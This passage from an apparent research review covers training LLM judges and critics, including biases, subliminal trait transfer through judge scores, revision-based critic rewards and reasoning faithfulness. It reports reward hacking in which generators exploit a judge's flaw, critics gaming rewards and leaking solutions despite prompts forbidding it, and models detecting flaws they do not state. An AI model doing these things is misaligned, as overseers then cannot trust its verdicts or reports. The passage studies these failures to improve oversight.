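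| Judge, all based on Llama 3.1 8B | Right in one order | Right in both orders | Verdict flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| J1, trained on pairs in both orders | 59.2 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| J1, rewarded only if right in both orders | 58.4 | 43.9 | 28.7 |
| J1, scoring each answer separately | – | 53.8 | 9.4 |

The untrained model was barely better than a coin flip by the stricter measure. Rewarding the model only when both verdicts were right helped, but having it score each answer separately helped more, because the order of the answers then can't affect the result. In this version, the model gives each answer a score from 0 to 10 and earns a reward if the better answer scores higher, which requires no new labels. Its weakness is that answers can tie, though averaging several scores makes ties less common.

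A judge can become more consistent and still favour answers in one position. JudgeLRM gave the same verdict in both orders for 84.5% of pairs, up from 77.1% for its starting model. When its verdict did change with the order, it favoured the second answer about twice as often as the first, a wider imbalance than before training. Its prompt told it to avoid bias from order, length and style, so a warning like this isn't enough to prevent order bias.

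Bias toward length or style is harder to test for than position bias because length and style often go with quality. A longer answer may be better because it contains more. The scalar Skywork model fell from 93.9% on RewardBench to 72.4% on RM-Bench, while JudgeLRM scored about 79% on both. This suggests that the scalar model relied more on style than JudgeLRM did, although the two benchmarks also contain different questions. The remedy is to include training pairs in which the better answer is shorter or plainer, so that length and style don't reliably signal quality. Having the judge solve the problem first also helps on questions with right answers, as the chemistry example shows.

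### Lucky guesses

A judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues found that this lowers the quality of critiques collected for imitation when they are filtered only by verdict, because half of all guesses pass the filter. Reference solutions helped, as they did for SCRIT, and so did training on several critiques of each solution, perhaps because their errors averaged out.

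Reinforcement learning handles pure guesses better than filtering does, because a way of reasoning that leads to a guess is rewarded on some questions and penalized on others, and over many questions these roughly cancel. A shortcut that works slightly more often than chance is a greater danger. If the longer answer is better in 60% of the training pairs, a judge can earn a reward 60% of the time by picking the longer answer, and training will strengthen that habit until the judge finds a better method. Requiring the right verdict with the answers in both orders cuts the success rate of random guessing from 50% to 25%, but it does nothing against the length shortcut, which gives the same verdict in either order.

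### Training a generator against the judge

A judge that does well on a benchmark can become unreliable once a generator trains on its verdicts. Pan and colleagues' explanation is that the number of possible answers grows exponentially with length, so any judge is trained on only a tiny fraction of them. As the generator changes, its answers move further from the judge's training examples, and the judge has to extrapolate. Even small changes in wording can shift a reward model's score considerably.

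Suppose a judge approves 80% of ordinary answers but approves every answer that contains a certain confident phrase, however bad the answer is. If the phrase appears in one answer in a thousand, the flaw lowers the judge's accuracy on a benchmark by at most 0.1 percentage points. During reinforcement learning, however, answers with the phrase always receive above-average reward, so they become more common. In this form of reward hacking, called over-optimisation, the generator eventually uses the phrase constantly, and the judge approves nearly everything while the real quality of the answers stagnates or falls.

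The penalty for drifting from a reference model slows this process but also limits what the generator can learn. Developers can also label the generator's latest answers and retrain the judge on them, much as Bao and colleagues kept their critic's training examples up to date. Either way, they need a measure of quality separate from the judge, such as known answers or human ratings, to know when to stop.

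Benchmark scores may be a poor guide to a judge's value in training even without this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had each judge rank a generator's answers once, then trained the generator on the resulting pairs, so it had no chance to exploit the judge's weaknesses over repeated rounds. Before this training, the generator had an average win rate of 5.3% on instruction-following tests. Training on rankings from either DeepSeek-GRM or RM-R1 raised it to 11.1%, although RM-R1 had scored 5 points higher on the benchmarks. Training on rankings from Mix-GRM, which had scored 14 points higher than DeepSeek-GRM, raised it to only 12.1%.

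### Hidden traits that pass through scores

A judge may also pass on preferences unrelated to the task. Earlier research on "subliminal learning" found that a model trained on number sequences written by another model can pick up that model's traits, such as a favourite animal. In reinforcement learning, the student receives only the judge's scores, but *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) shows that these can be enough to pass on the judge's preferences.

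The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, in groups of eight, and trained for 80 steps of GRPO. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model that the researchers had either told to love a particular animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. The reward was the log of the probability the judge assigned to the list. The researchers paired every run for one animal, such as a sloth, with a matching run for another, such as a lemur. They compared how far each student's probabilities had moved towards the first animal's name on 40 questions about preferences. Comparing paired runs removes changes that any judge would have caused.

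Of the 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, Kim and Choi excluded two because too few of the lists followed the rules. In 17 of the other 46, the student moved towards its judge's animal by a statistically significant amount, after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives to 5%. Six of the 17 used only numbers. None of the 46 showed a significant movement the other way.

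When the researchers trained both students on the average of the two judges' scores, the students changed as much as before but no longer differed from each other. When they kept only the order of the eight scores, the effect did not detectably change. The order carries the trait through accidental features of the lists. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and naming an animal in the prompt shifted the size of the numbers they favoured. A judge told to hate the animal largely kept its preference for certain sizes of number, so much of what passes to the student may come from the mention of the animal and not the attitude towards it.

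The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7% between the matching runs. The researchers also sampled answers in 12 combinations. The student's choice of animal shifted towards the judge's in two of them, but neither shift was significant after correction for the number of tests. No combination showed significant transfer when the judge came from the other model family, nor did any of the 16 tests with larger 8B judges. Using a judge unrelated to the generator may therefore reduce the risk, though these tests could have missed smaller effects.

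Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges told to love being rude, harsh or persuasive. By the last step, six of the 12 combinations showed significant transfer, four towards the judge's trait and two away from it. In the clearest case, a Qwen student described its own manner as harsher, although neither "harsh" nor "gentle" had appeared in its lists. But where the students' implied choices between descriptions shifted towards the judge's trait, they shifted by at most one percentage point.

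Unlike the others in this section, the judge in this study writes no critique and gives no verdict. The probability of a whole list is a very fine-grained score, and meaningless text has little real quality for it to measure. A judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect" sorts eight answers into two groups, which leaves much less room for a hidden preference. Ranking all eight leaves more room, since the order alone was enough to transfer the trait. Kim and Choi suggest testing a judge before training by comparing the scores it gives the student's own outputs when told to hold a trait and when told to hold the opposite one. In the experiments with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, this kind of check predicted which combinations would show no transfer.

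## Rewarding a critic for the revision it leads to

A critic can learn to give accurate verdicts without learning to give useful advice. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on about 10,000 critiques by a larger model, all with correct verdicts. On solutions to the 2025 AIME competition, the fine-tuned critic's verdicts were right 80.6% of the time, up from 51.8% before training. But when the model that wrote the solutions revised them using these critiques, its accuracy was only 15.0%, compared with 14.5% using the untrained critic's critiques and 14.4% with no revision. Many of the critiques located an error but offered only vague suggestions for fixing it, or repeated what the problem asked for.

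Another way to train a critic is to have the generator revise its answer using the critique, then reward the critic if the new answer is right. This doesn't require anyone to define a good critique or label examples of one. In the simplest version, only the critic is trained and the generator stays fixed. Bao and colleagues used a reward of this kind to train one model as both generator and critic.

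### CTRL

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, developed this version for programming and called it CTRL. A revised program scores 1 if it passes all the unit tests and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the critic to maximise

J = average score of the revision, over problems, first programs, critiques and revisions

The generator is Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model, and the critic starts as a copy of it. Each critique contains an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The critic is prompted not to provide direct solutions. After training, the critic works without test results.

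Few of the untrained model's critiques lead to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning would have little to reward at first. CTRL therefore begins with a supervised stage, in which a program runs the generator's code on the tests and turns the outcome into a hint.

| Outcome of the tests | Hint for the critic |
|---|---|
| All pass | The program is correct, so give brief positive feedback |
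| All fail | The program is entirely wrong, so recommend starting again |
| Some pass | The input, expected output and actual output of a failed test |
| The program crashes | The code responsible and the error message |

The model can see the hint when it writes a critique, and the researchers discard any critique that mentions the hint. They then remove the hints and fine-tune the critic on the remaining critiques, much as other developers hide a reference solution.

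The second stage is reinforcement learning on 18,820 problems. For each problem, the generator writes four programs. The critic writes eight critiques of each program, the generator makes one revision per critique, and GRPO compares the eight results.

This reward is noisy because it depends on randomness in the generator's sampling as well as on the critique. Suppose one critique leads to a correct revision 30% of the time and a second, worse critique does so 10% of the time. If one revision is sampled for each, the better critique scores higher in 27% of comparisons, the worse one scores higher in 7%, and they tie in the other 66%. The reward therefore favours the worse critique in about a fifth of the comparisons that aren't ties.

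Xie and colleagues first tried PPO, the algorithm that OpenAI used for CriticGPT. PPO trains a value function to predict a critique's reward when only part of the critique has been written. These predictions were unstable. The researchers think this is because a critique works or fails as a whole, so the value function could not learn which parts had earned the reward. For example, a critique with a good diagnosis may still fail if its last suggestion is wrong. GRPO avoids the problem by comparing finished critiques with each other.

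PPO can still work with this kind of reward. Xi and colleagues compared CTRL with Retroformer, an earlier method that uses PPO, on three sets of mathematics problems. With 7B models, Retroformer's final accuracy was within 1.6 points of CTRL's on all three.

### Results on competition programming

CodeContests is a collection of difficult programming-competition problems. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder solved them with different kinds of feedback. All figures are percentages of all answers, so the pass rate in each row is 7.88 plus the repaired share minus the spoiled share.

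| Feedback | Pass rate | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, first answer only | 7.88 | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Untrained critic (self-critique) | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic after the supervised stage | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
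| The same critic, two rounds | 14.18 | 7.27 | 0.97 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

The trained critic matched the untrained critic that could see the test results. The supervised stage alone helped no more than self-critique. It led the generator to repair more wrong answers, but also to spoil 38% of its right ones (3.03 of 7.88 points). Reinforcement learning cut this to 11%. Of the 3.4 points it added to the pass rate, 2.2 came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones.

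The trained critic still fixed only about 5% of wrong answers in one round. These problems are hard for this generator, and most of the ones it failed were too hard for the critic as well.

### Accuracy over repeated rounds

In Xie and colleagues' model of repeated revision, an answer is always either right or wrong. Each round changes accuracy according to Zhang's revision formula, given earlier. The repair rate is what Zhang calls the recovery rate, and the keep rate is 1 minus the harm rate.

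Take a generator that is right 10% of the time, with a critic that helps it keep 90% of right answers and repair 30% of wrong ones. After one round, 9 of its 10 right answers per hundred survive and 27 of the 90 wrong ones become right, so accuracy is 36%. After the second round it is about 52%, and after the third 61%. The gains shrink because there are fewer wrong answers left to repair and more right ones to spoil. They stop when the two balance:

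ceiling = repair rate ÷ (repair rate + 1 − keep rate)

Here the ceiling is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 75%. With a weaker critic that keeps 70% of correct answers and repairs 15% of wrong ones, it is 0.15 ÷ 0.45, or 33%. The starting accuracy does not affect the ceiling, so a generator that starts at 90% would fall to 84% after one round with the better critic.

In their simulations, Xie and colleagues also let a judge choose among the attempts, which raises the results further. They found that good critiques could make up for a weak judge. But they set judging ability and critique quality separately, whereas a real critic that misjudges right answers will also tend to cause more of them to be revised into wrong ones.

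The model overestimates CTRL's pass rates. If the critic's first-round rates held, the pass rate would be 15.0% after two rounds, 17.8% after three and 22.0% after five. The measured rates were 14.18%, 15.15% and 16.24%. The most likely reason is that the easiest repairs happen first, so the repair rate falls. Revision also stops once the critic approves an answer, so wrongly approved answers are not revised again.

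### Timid and aggressive critics

The two-state model shows that a critic has to preserve right answers as well as correct wrong ones. Xi and colleagues argue that a reward based only on revisions does not teach a critic to do both. They tested three such rewards on grade-school mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-3B.

| Original answer | Revised answer | Reward for a right revision | Reward for improvement | Reward for correction |
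|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first two rewards, the generator spoiled fewer right answers, but its repair rate barely improved because the critic tended to encourage it to leave answers alone. The third reward made the critic more likely to call for changes, which led to more repairs but no comparable fall in the number of spoiled answers. Each reward made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

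Xi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the rewards depend on the generator's answers and neglect discrimination. A simple calculation shows how a critic that can't tell whether an answer is right might drift towards either approval or criticism. Suppose the critic estimates a 70% chance that the answer is right. If it approves the answer, the generator keeps it. If it criticises the answer, the generator keeps a right answer 70% of the time and repairs a wrong one 30% of the time.

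| Critic's choice | Right revision | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Criticise | 0.58 | −0.12 | 0.19 |

The first two rewards favour approval and the third favours criticism. With each of them, the critic can raise its average reward by changing how readily it criticises, without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The first two rewards are equivalent when training compares several critiques of the same answer, because the improvement reward only subtracts the original answer's score, which is the same for every critique in the group. The correction reward differs from them only in giving a fifth as much weight to keeping right answers right. GRPO would remove that difference because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Xi and colleagues use RLOO, which also compares outputs within a group but does not divide by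 the standard deviation.

### Combining the two rewards

Their remedy, Critique-RL, has two stages. The critic first learns to imitate 6,000 critiques that led to correct revisions. Stage one of reinforcement learning rewards only correct verdicts, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model. In stage two, the reward is

revision is right (1 or 0) + β₁ × verdict is right (1 or 0) − β₂ × distance from the stage-one critic

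The last two terms help the critic keep its ability to judge while it learns to give better advice. The weight β₁ is 0.2 in the description of the main experiments but 0.9 in an appendix, which reports that the results are not sensitive to β₁.

The next table gives the results for 7B models on the three subjects in the training data. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra questions. The last column shows how often the critic's verdicts were right on MATH, a set of competition problems. All figures are percentages.

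| Critic | MATH | Grade-school problems | AQuA | Verdicts on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 | – |
| Imitation only | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.4 | 67.6 |
| Retroformer | 52.3 | 80.8 | 63.4 | 68.0 |
| CTRL | 53.9 | 81.4 | 65.0 | 71.4 |
| Critique-RL | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 | 85.2 |

Compared with using no critic, Critique-RL raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points and CTRL by 5.1. The gap in how well the two critics judged answers was larger still. CTRL's results on CodeContests also suggest that a revision reward does little to help a critic tell right answers from wrong ones. The critic's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the supervised stage but only to 69.1 after reinforcement learning. Even so, CTRL's critic became neither timid nor aggressive on those problems. It led to more repairs and fewer spoiled answers, so revision rewards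 don't always cause the failures that Xi and colleagues describe.

Keeping the verdict reward seems to matter more than giving it a separate stage. For the 3B model, the full method reached 48.6% on MATH. Skipping stage one lowered this to 47.6%, and removing the protections for discrimination from stage two lowered it to 47.3%. Stopping after stage one gave 45.9%. On AQuA, replacing the reward for a right revision with the one for improvement lowered the score by 2.8 points. If all the critiques in each group were of the same answer, the two rewards were equivalent and that difference was due to chance, so the smaller differences between versions are weak evidence.

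Developers could instead train the generator. Xi and colleagues trained the 7B generator with reinforcement learning, and it reached 49.8% on MATH, or 52.4% with a majority vote over three answers. Without this training, the generator reached 58.4% when paired with the Critique-RL critic. Together they produce two answers and one critique per problem. SCoRe, which trains a model to correct itself, came closer to that score, with 56.5%.

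RefCritic also combines the two rewards, but it counts revisions only when the critic correctly flags a wrong answer. Any correct verdict earns 1 point, and a correct flag also earns the share of revisions following the critique that are right. This design tilts the critic slightly towards flagging. If 40% of revisions succeed and the critic thinks an answer is 55% likely to be right, approving it earns an average of 0.55 points, while flagging it earns 0.45 × 1.4, or 0.63.

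To save computing time, Tang and colleagues first trained on verdicts alone and then added the revision reward. In the second phase, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy after revision rose from 18.5% to 21.2% on the 2025 AIME and by about four points on two other tests. A stronger reasoning model of the same size gained only 1.2 points on the 2025 AIME and lost slightly on the other two. Some of these changes could come from the extra training rather than the new reward.

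Another approach is to train the generator to resist bad criticism. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer science questions, then gave them randomly chosen feedback that challenged the answer, supported it or neutrally asked for a check. The model earns 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one. It loses 1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one and 0.1 for staying wrong. A reward for the final answer alone would treat a correction the same as an answer that had been right all along. Average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4B model, although part of the gain may come from a separately trained module that determines the final answer. This training should limit the damage from a critic's false alarms, but it does not train the critic.

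### Tasks without a checkable answer

For essays and summaries, a judge model can compare the revision with the original. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, using a method called Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO). The generator makes five revisions from each critique. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compares each revision with the original twice, reversing the order the second time. A win for the revision counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and the average is the critique's utility. A critique with seven wins, two ties and one loss in its ten comparisons has a utility of 0.8.

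RCO collects these scores in advance and then trains the critic towards a target distribution:

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × e^(utility ÷ β)

The setting β controls how strongly a critique's utility affects its probability. If β is 0.2 and two critiques start out equally likely, the one with a utility of 0.8 should become 2.7 times as likely as the one with 0.6.

Yu and colleagues also tried the obvious alternative, which is to ask the same judge which of two critiques is better and train the critic on its preferences. They compared the two methods on dialogue, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. With a critic based on Llama 3 8B, revisions had an average utility of 84.3% after RCO and 72.9% after training on preferences between critiques, as measured by GPT-4's comparisons. The untrained critic did better than the one trained on preferences, at 75.8%.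 In a separate test with people, critiques that readers preferred did not reliably lead to better revisions. The critic trained on preferences between critiques tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions.

A generator may also be unable to carry out good advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* gives an example in which Qwen3-8B revises a martial-arts story. A critique by the larger Qwen3-32B asked for coordinated changes to the symbolism, the villain's motives, the climax and the ending. A judge model rated this critique 9.00 out of 10, against 8.33 for one by Qwen3-8B that asked for a few local changes. But when the judge rated how well each revision followed its critique, the revision based on Qwen3-32B's critique scored 3.50 and the one based on Qwen3-8B's scored 8.75. Across 1,000 writing tasks, larger critics wrote higher-scoring critiques,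 but these led to little extra improvement from the same generator.

The researchers therefore reward advice that this particular generator can use. Their judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the request, the original answer, the critique and the revision. It gives a single score from 1 to 10, called TAISCORE, based on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the targeted aspect improves, and whether both stay faithful to the request.

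As the generator improves, it makes different mistakes and can handle harder advice, so the co-evolving version alternates between training the critic and training the generator for three rounds. In each round, the critic trains on the current generator's answers and revisions, and the generator then trains to prefer its successful revisions to its original answers. Without a critic, the generator's score on WritingBench, a test of varied writing tasks, rose from 72.3 to 76.7 out of 100. Training the critic once and then the generator once, on the same total amount of data, gave 76.0. Model judges gave these scores. Three people also compared answers to 50 of the requests, and by majority vote they preferred the co-evolved generator's answer 36 times and the other generator's 5 times, with 8 ties.

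### Repairs the generator could have made alone

A generator may fix its answer simply because it gets a second attempt. If it repairs 60% of its wrong answers without any advice, a critique that adds nothing will earn an average reward of 0.6. A critique that raises the repair rate to 80% will earn 0.8, but only 0.2 of that is due to its content.

This is less of a problem in training than it might seem, because GRPO compares critiques of the same answer, so the generator's unaided success rate cancels out. But the training signal is weaker. If the generator has a 90% chance of fixing a wrong answer unaided, and the critiques make no difference, all eight revisions in a group will succeed 43% of the time, and the critic will learn nothing from those groups.

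The problem is more serious when developers report how much a critic helps, because comparing accuracy before and after revision includes repairs the generator would have made without a critic. In Yu and colleagues' tests, generators that revised without a critic improved on the original answer 72.6% of the time, again counting ties as half. GPT-4 gave the original answers an average rating of 5.25, these unaided revisions 5.97, and revisions made with the RCO critic (based on Llama 3 8B) 6.62, so just over half of the total improvement needed no critic.

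*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* separates these effects more carefully. Without further training, Qwen3-8B revised the same answers to the WritingBench requests under different conditions. The original answers scored 72.33 on average.

| Feedback | Change in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every answer | +1.01 |
| A critique of some other answer, by the TAISCORE critic | +0.55 |
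| Critique by untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques | +1.90 |
| Critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 |
| Critic rewarded with TAISCORE | +2.78 |

Revising without feedback produced about a third of the improvement seen with the TAISCORE critic. The rest depended on the content of the critique, since critiques written for other answers helped less than no critique. The critic rewarded only for better revisions did not collapse into generic advice either. It performed better than the critic rewarded for the quality of its critiques, but worse than the TAISCORE critic.

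These results support judging the critique and the revision together, but all the scores come from models. When Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 examples with the same instructions, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on 77.9% of comparisons between critiques of the same answer, excluding ties. Two models can make the same mistakes about which changes improve writing, so this agreement mainly shows that the reward isn't specific to one judge.

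On CodeContests, the model's ability to fix its answers without help can explain little of CTRL's gain. In the closest comparison, self-critique raised the pass rate by only half a point, while the trained critic raised it by nearly four.

### Critiques that supply the solution

A critic can also earn the reward by solving the problem and giving the generator the solution. One CodeContests problem involves a circle of numbers and specifies whether each neighbouring pair is equal. The program must decide whether any set of numbers fits. CTRL's critic correctly identified that the generator's program mishandled the point where the circle closes. It then recommended grouping positions marked as equal and checking that no pair marked as unequal shares a group. This complete method leaves the generator only the coding, although the prompt had forbidden direct solutions.

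It is also good advice, and the two are hard to separate because explaining an error often requires saying what would have been right. The generator does seem to adopt the critic's methods, including poor ones. On another problem, CTRL's critic recommended checking every possible substring of a text, which is simple but slow. On the benchmark that includes this problem, 16.6% of programs ran out of time after CTRL's critiques, up from 10.5% before, though the overall pass rate rose.

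Whether this matters depends on the critic's purpose. If the aim is only to get more right answers, a critic that solves the problem itself is useful. In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the critic is trained on examples, without a revision reward, and writes the improved answer itself. GPT-5 judged 73% of these answers better than the originals, but that figure depends on how well the critic writes and solves problems, as well as how well it finds faults. For scalable oversight, a critic that only states another answer is much less useful. A person who can't check the first answer may not be able to check the second, and needs to know where the first one goes wrong.

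Developers have tried several ways to stop critics from giving away answers. Tang and colleagues filtered RefCritic's first training examples to remove critiques that risked revealing the solution, but neither of their two later rewards penalises a critic for revealing it. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a filter that drops a criticism if it contains the reference answer and the student's solution does not. A filter like this works when the answer is a number but would miss a full method described in words.

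Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, faced the same problem with a model that rewrites questions to make them easier for other models to answer. It earns a reward when the other model answers correctly, so it can cheat by putting the answer in the question. Their reward is

answer is right (1 or 0) − λ × leak (1 or 0)

A separate model detects leaks by measuring how predictable the right answer is before and after the rewriting. The leak score is 1 if the answer becomes more predictable by more than a set factor. The same penalty could apply to critiques, but it would need a high threshold, because a critique that correctly explains an error also makes the right answer more predictable.

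Controlled comparisons can show how much of a critic's benefit comes from the answers it supplies. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* sets out three conditions: a critique without the reference answer, the reference answer without a critique, and a fixed instruction to check the reasoning and try again. For a critic like CTRL's, which has no reference answer, the second condition would use the critic's own solution. If that solution alone improved the generator's results as much as the full critique did, the revision reward would mostly have trained the critic to solve problems.

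## Whether the written critique gives the reasons behind the verdict

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict doesn't check the critique itself, and rewarding it for successful revisions checks the critique only indirectly. A critic may detect a flaw but not mention it, reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, or invent a flaw, and each of these failures needs a different test.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

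Saunders and colleagues trained one model to write summaries, judge them and criticise them. They could therefore compare what its judgements and its critiques revealed about the same summaries:

1. The model writes two summaries in answer to the same question.
2. It scores each summary by the probability that it has flaws, and the researchers keep the one with the lower score.
3. The model also writes a critique of each summary. Labellers judge whether the critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers keep the summary with the milder criticism.
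4. Labellers rate the summaries chosen in each way, along with summaries the model wrote in a single attempt.

The differences in quality are called generator-discriminator-critique gaps. If choosing summaries by the yes-or-no score gives better summaries than choosing them by the critiques, the model seems to have information about quality that its critiques leave out.

Suppose 40% of summaries have no flaws, so 48% of pairs contain exactly one flawless summary. If choosing by the yes-or-no score selects the flawless summary in 80% of those pairs, 54.4% of all selected summaries are flawless. If choosing by the critiques selects it in 65% of those pairs, 47.2% are flawless, so the gap between judging and critiquing is 7.2 points.

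Both methods usually chose better summaries than a single attempt produced. The yes-or-no score did better than the critiques by about the same amount at every model size. Among artificial tasks with known answers, the yes-or-no score also did better on logic puzzles, where a critique had to name a condition that the answer violated, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading-comprehension questions.

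Saunders and colleagues describe several problems with the comparison. Labellers check each critique, so a critic can guess at a flaw and have a person confirm it, while the yes-or-no score is produced without this check. This should make the critiques look better, so the real gap on summaries could be larger. But the yes-or-no score may reflect style. If some labellers wrote weaker summaries than others, the model could learn to mark down their style without detecting a particular flaw, and so have nothing specific to put in a critique. Labellers also missed flaws when they rated the summaries. The models were trained only by imitation, so the result may not hold for critics trained with reinforcement learning.

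The more recent *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) compares models' verdicts with their internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. It tested 50 open models as judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts matched human labels 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict the human labels from the same judges' activations, was right 84.6% of the time.

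Much of that accuracy could come from length, because always choosing the shorter answer is right 79.9% of the time on this benchmark. After the researchers removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probe was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The probe's advantage over the judges' verdicts disappears where surface features are less misleading. On one set of ordinary human preferences, the probe was right 55.5% of the time, while the verdicts, averaged over both answer orders, were right 58.2% of the time.

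The probe learned from human labels that the judge did not have. It shows that a judge's activations contain useful information, but not that the judge used it or could have put it into words. Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that editing activations in the middle layers changed the verdicts, so those layers influence the decision. They do not claim that the judges relied on the particular information the probe extracts. Their study supports the general idea that models contain more information than they express, but it doesn't measure critiques, so it doesn't repeat the 2022 comparison.

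### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. A user describes freezing during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a short list of suggestions. The other explains the biology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but only because its bullet points make it easy to scan. A generator trained on that judge's verdicts could learn to write more lists rather than to be more sympathetic.

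Two teams at Alibaba used HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers in which people explained their preferences, to measure how often this happens. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract the main arguments from the human's critique and the judge's, leaving out minor complaints. It then measures their overlap with an F1 score, which falls when the judge misses a human argument or adds one the human didn't make. A critique counts as sound if it scores above 0.5.

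When Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict, its critique failed this test 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7B version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A mathematics problem has many possible answers, so a flawed solution rarely reaches the right one by luck, whereas a judge chooses between only two.

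*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a finer measure. GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate, concrete reasons, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven reasons. Each judge then listed its own five main reasons, and another model matched the two lists. Each reason could be matched only once, so one broad remark could not count as a match for several specific reasons. The score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the human reasons that the judge also gave.

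In one example, the user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose the right answer. The human reviewer had given four reasons, among them that the rejected advertisements were too long and never named the game. o3's critique checked the length, pointed out the missing name and matched three of the four reasons. o3-mini's critique matched none of them, instead praising the preferred answer's emoji and its heading, which labelled the advertisements as under 100 characters, without checking their length.

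The best of the 19 models matched only about 40% of the human reasons. A model that misses a human reason may still give valid reasons of its own, because two careful reviewers may notice different things. The limit of five reasons also prevents a perfect score when the person gave more than five. Comparisons between models are more informative than the scores alone. Across the whole benchmark, o3-mini chose the right answer about as often as o3 but matched almost 50% fewer human reasons.

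The paper calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, this term usually means that a model behaves well during training to hide different goals. o3-mini may simply have relied on superficial features that happened to favour the better answer, and nothing in these results suggests that it was hiding anything.

The measured rate depends heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues checked whether a judge's critique included the main reasons in a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, the critique did not include them in 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's right verdicts, less than half the rate that Wang, Wang and colleagues reported. Across three benchmarks and many judges, the rate ranged from under 2% to 62%. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rates, but it had also prepared the reference explanations and scored the results. On two of the benchmarks, it had been given only the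 preferred answer, with no human explanation to summarise.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

Both Alibaba teams found that rewarding good reasons improves critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply two scores:

reward = match with the human reasons × verdict is right (1 or 0)

The matching score is higher when the judge puts the shared reasons near the top of its list. The table compares the starting model with judges trained on verdicts alone and judges trained on this combined reward. All figures are percentages.

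| | Before training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reasons matched on HelpSteer3 | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Human reasons matched on creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other | 17.8 | 62.0 | 0.05 |

Rewarding a judge only for right verdicts made its reasons worse, even though it earned nearly the same reward for verdicts throughout training as a judge that was also rewarded for matching human reasons. A reward for verdicts alone does nothing to preserve careful checking. The combined reward greatly improved the match with human reasons on HelpSteer3, which supplied the human reasons for training, but improved it by only 1.4 points on creative writing reviewed by other people. Part of what the judge learned may be what HelpSteer3's reviewers tend to mention.

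Compared with training on verdicts alone, the combined reward also raised average accuracy across two benchmarks, from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14B judge and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30B judge.

Lai and colleagues saw a similar effect with their own reference reasons. For a 14B judge on HelpSteer3, the share of right verdicts with wrong reasons rose from 40% to 47% after training on verdicts alone, but fell to 29% after training on both verdicts and reasons. For an 8B judge, the share stayed at about 45% after training on verdicts alone, so such training doesn't always make reasons worse.

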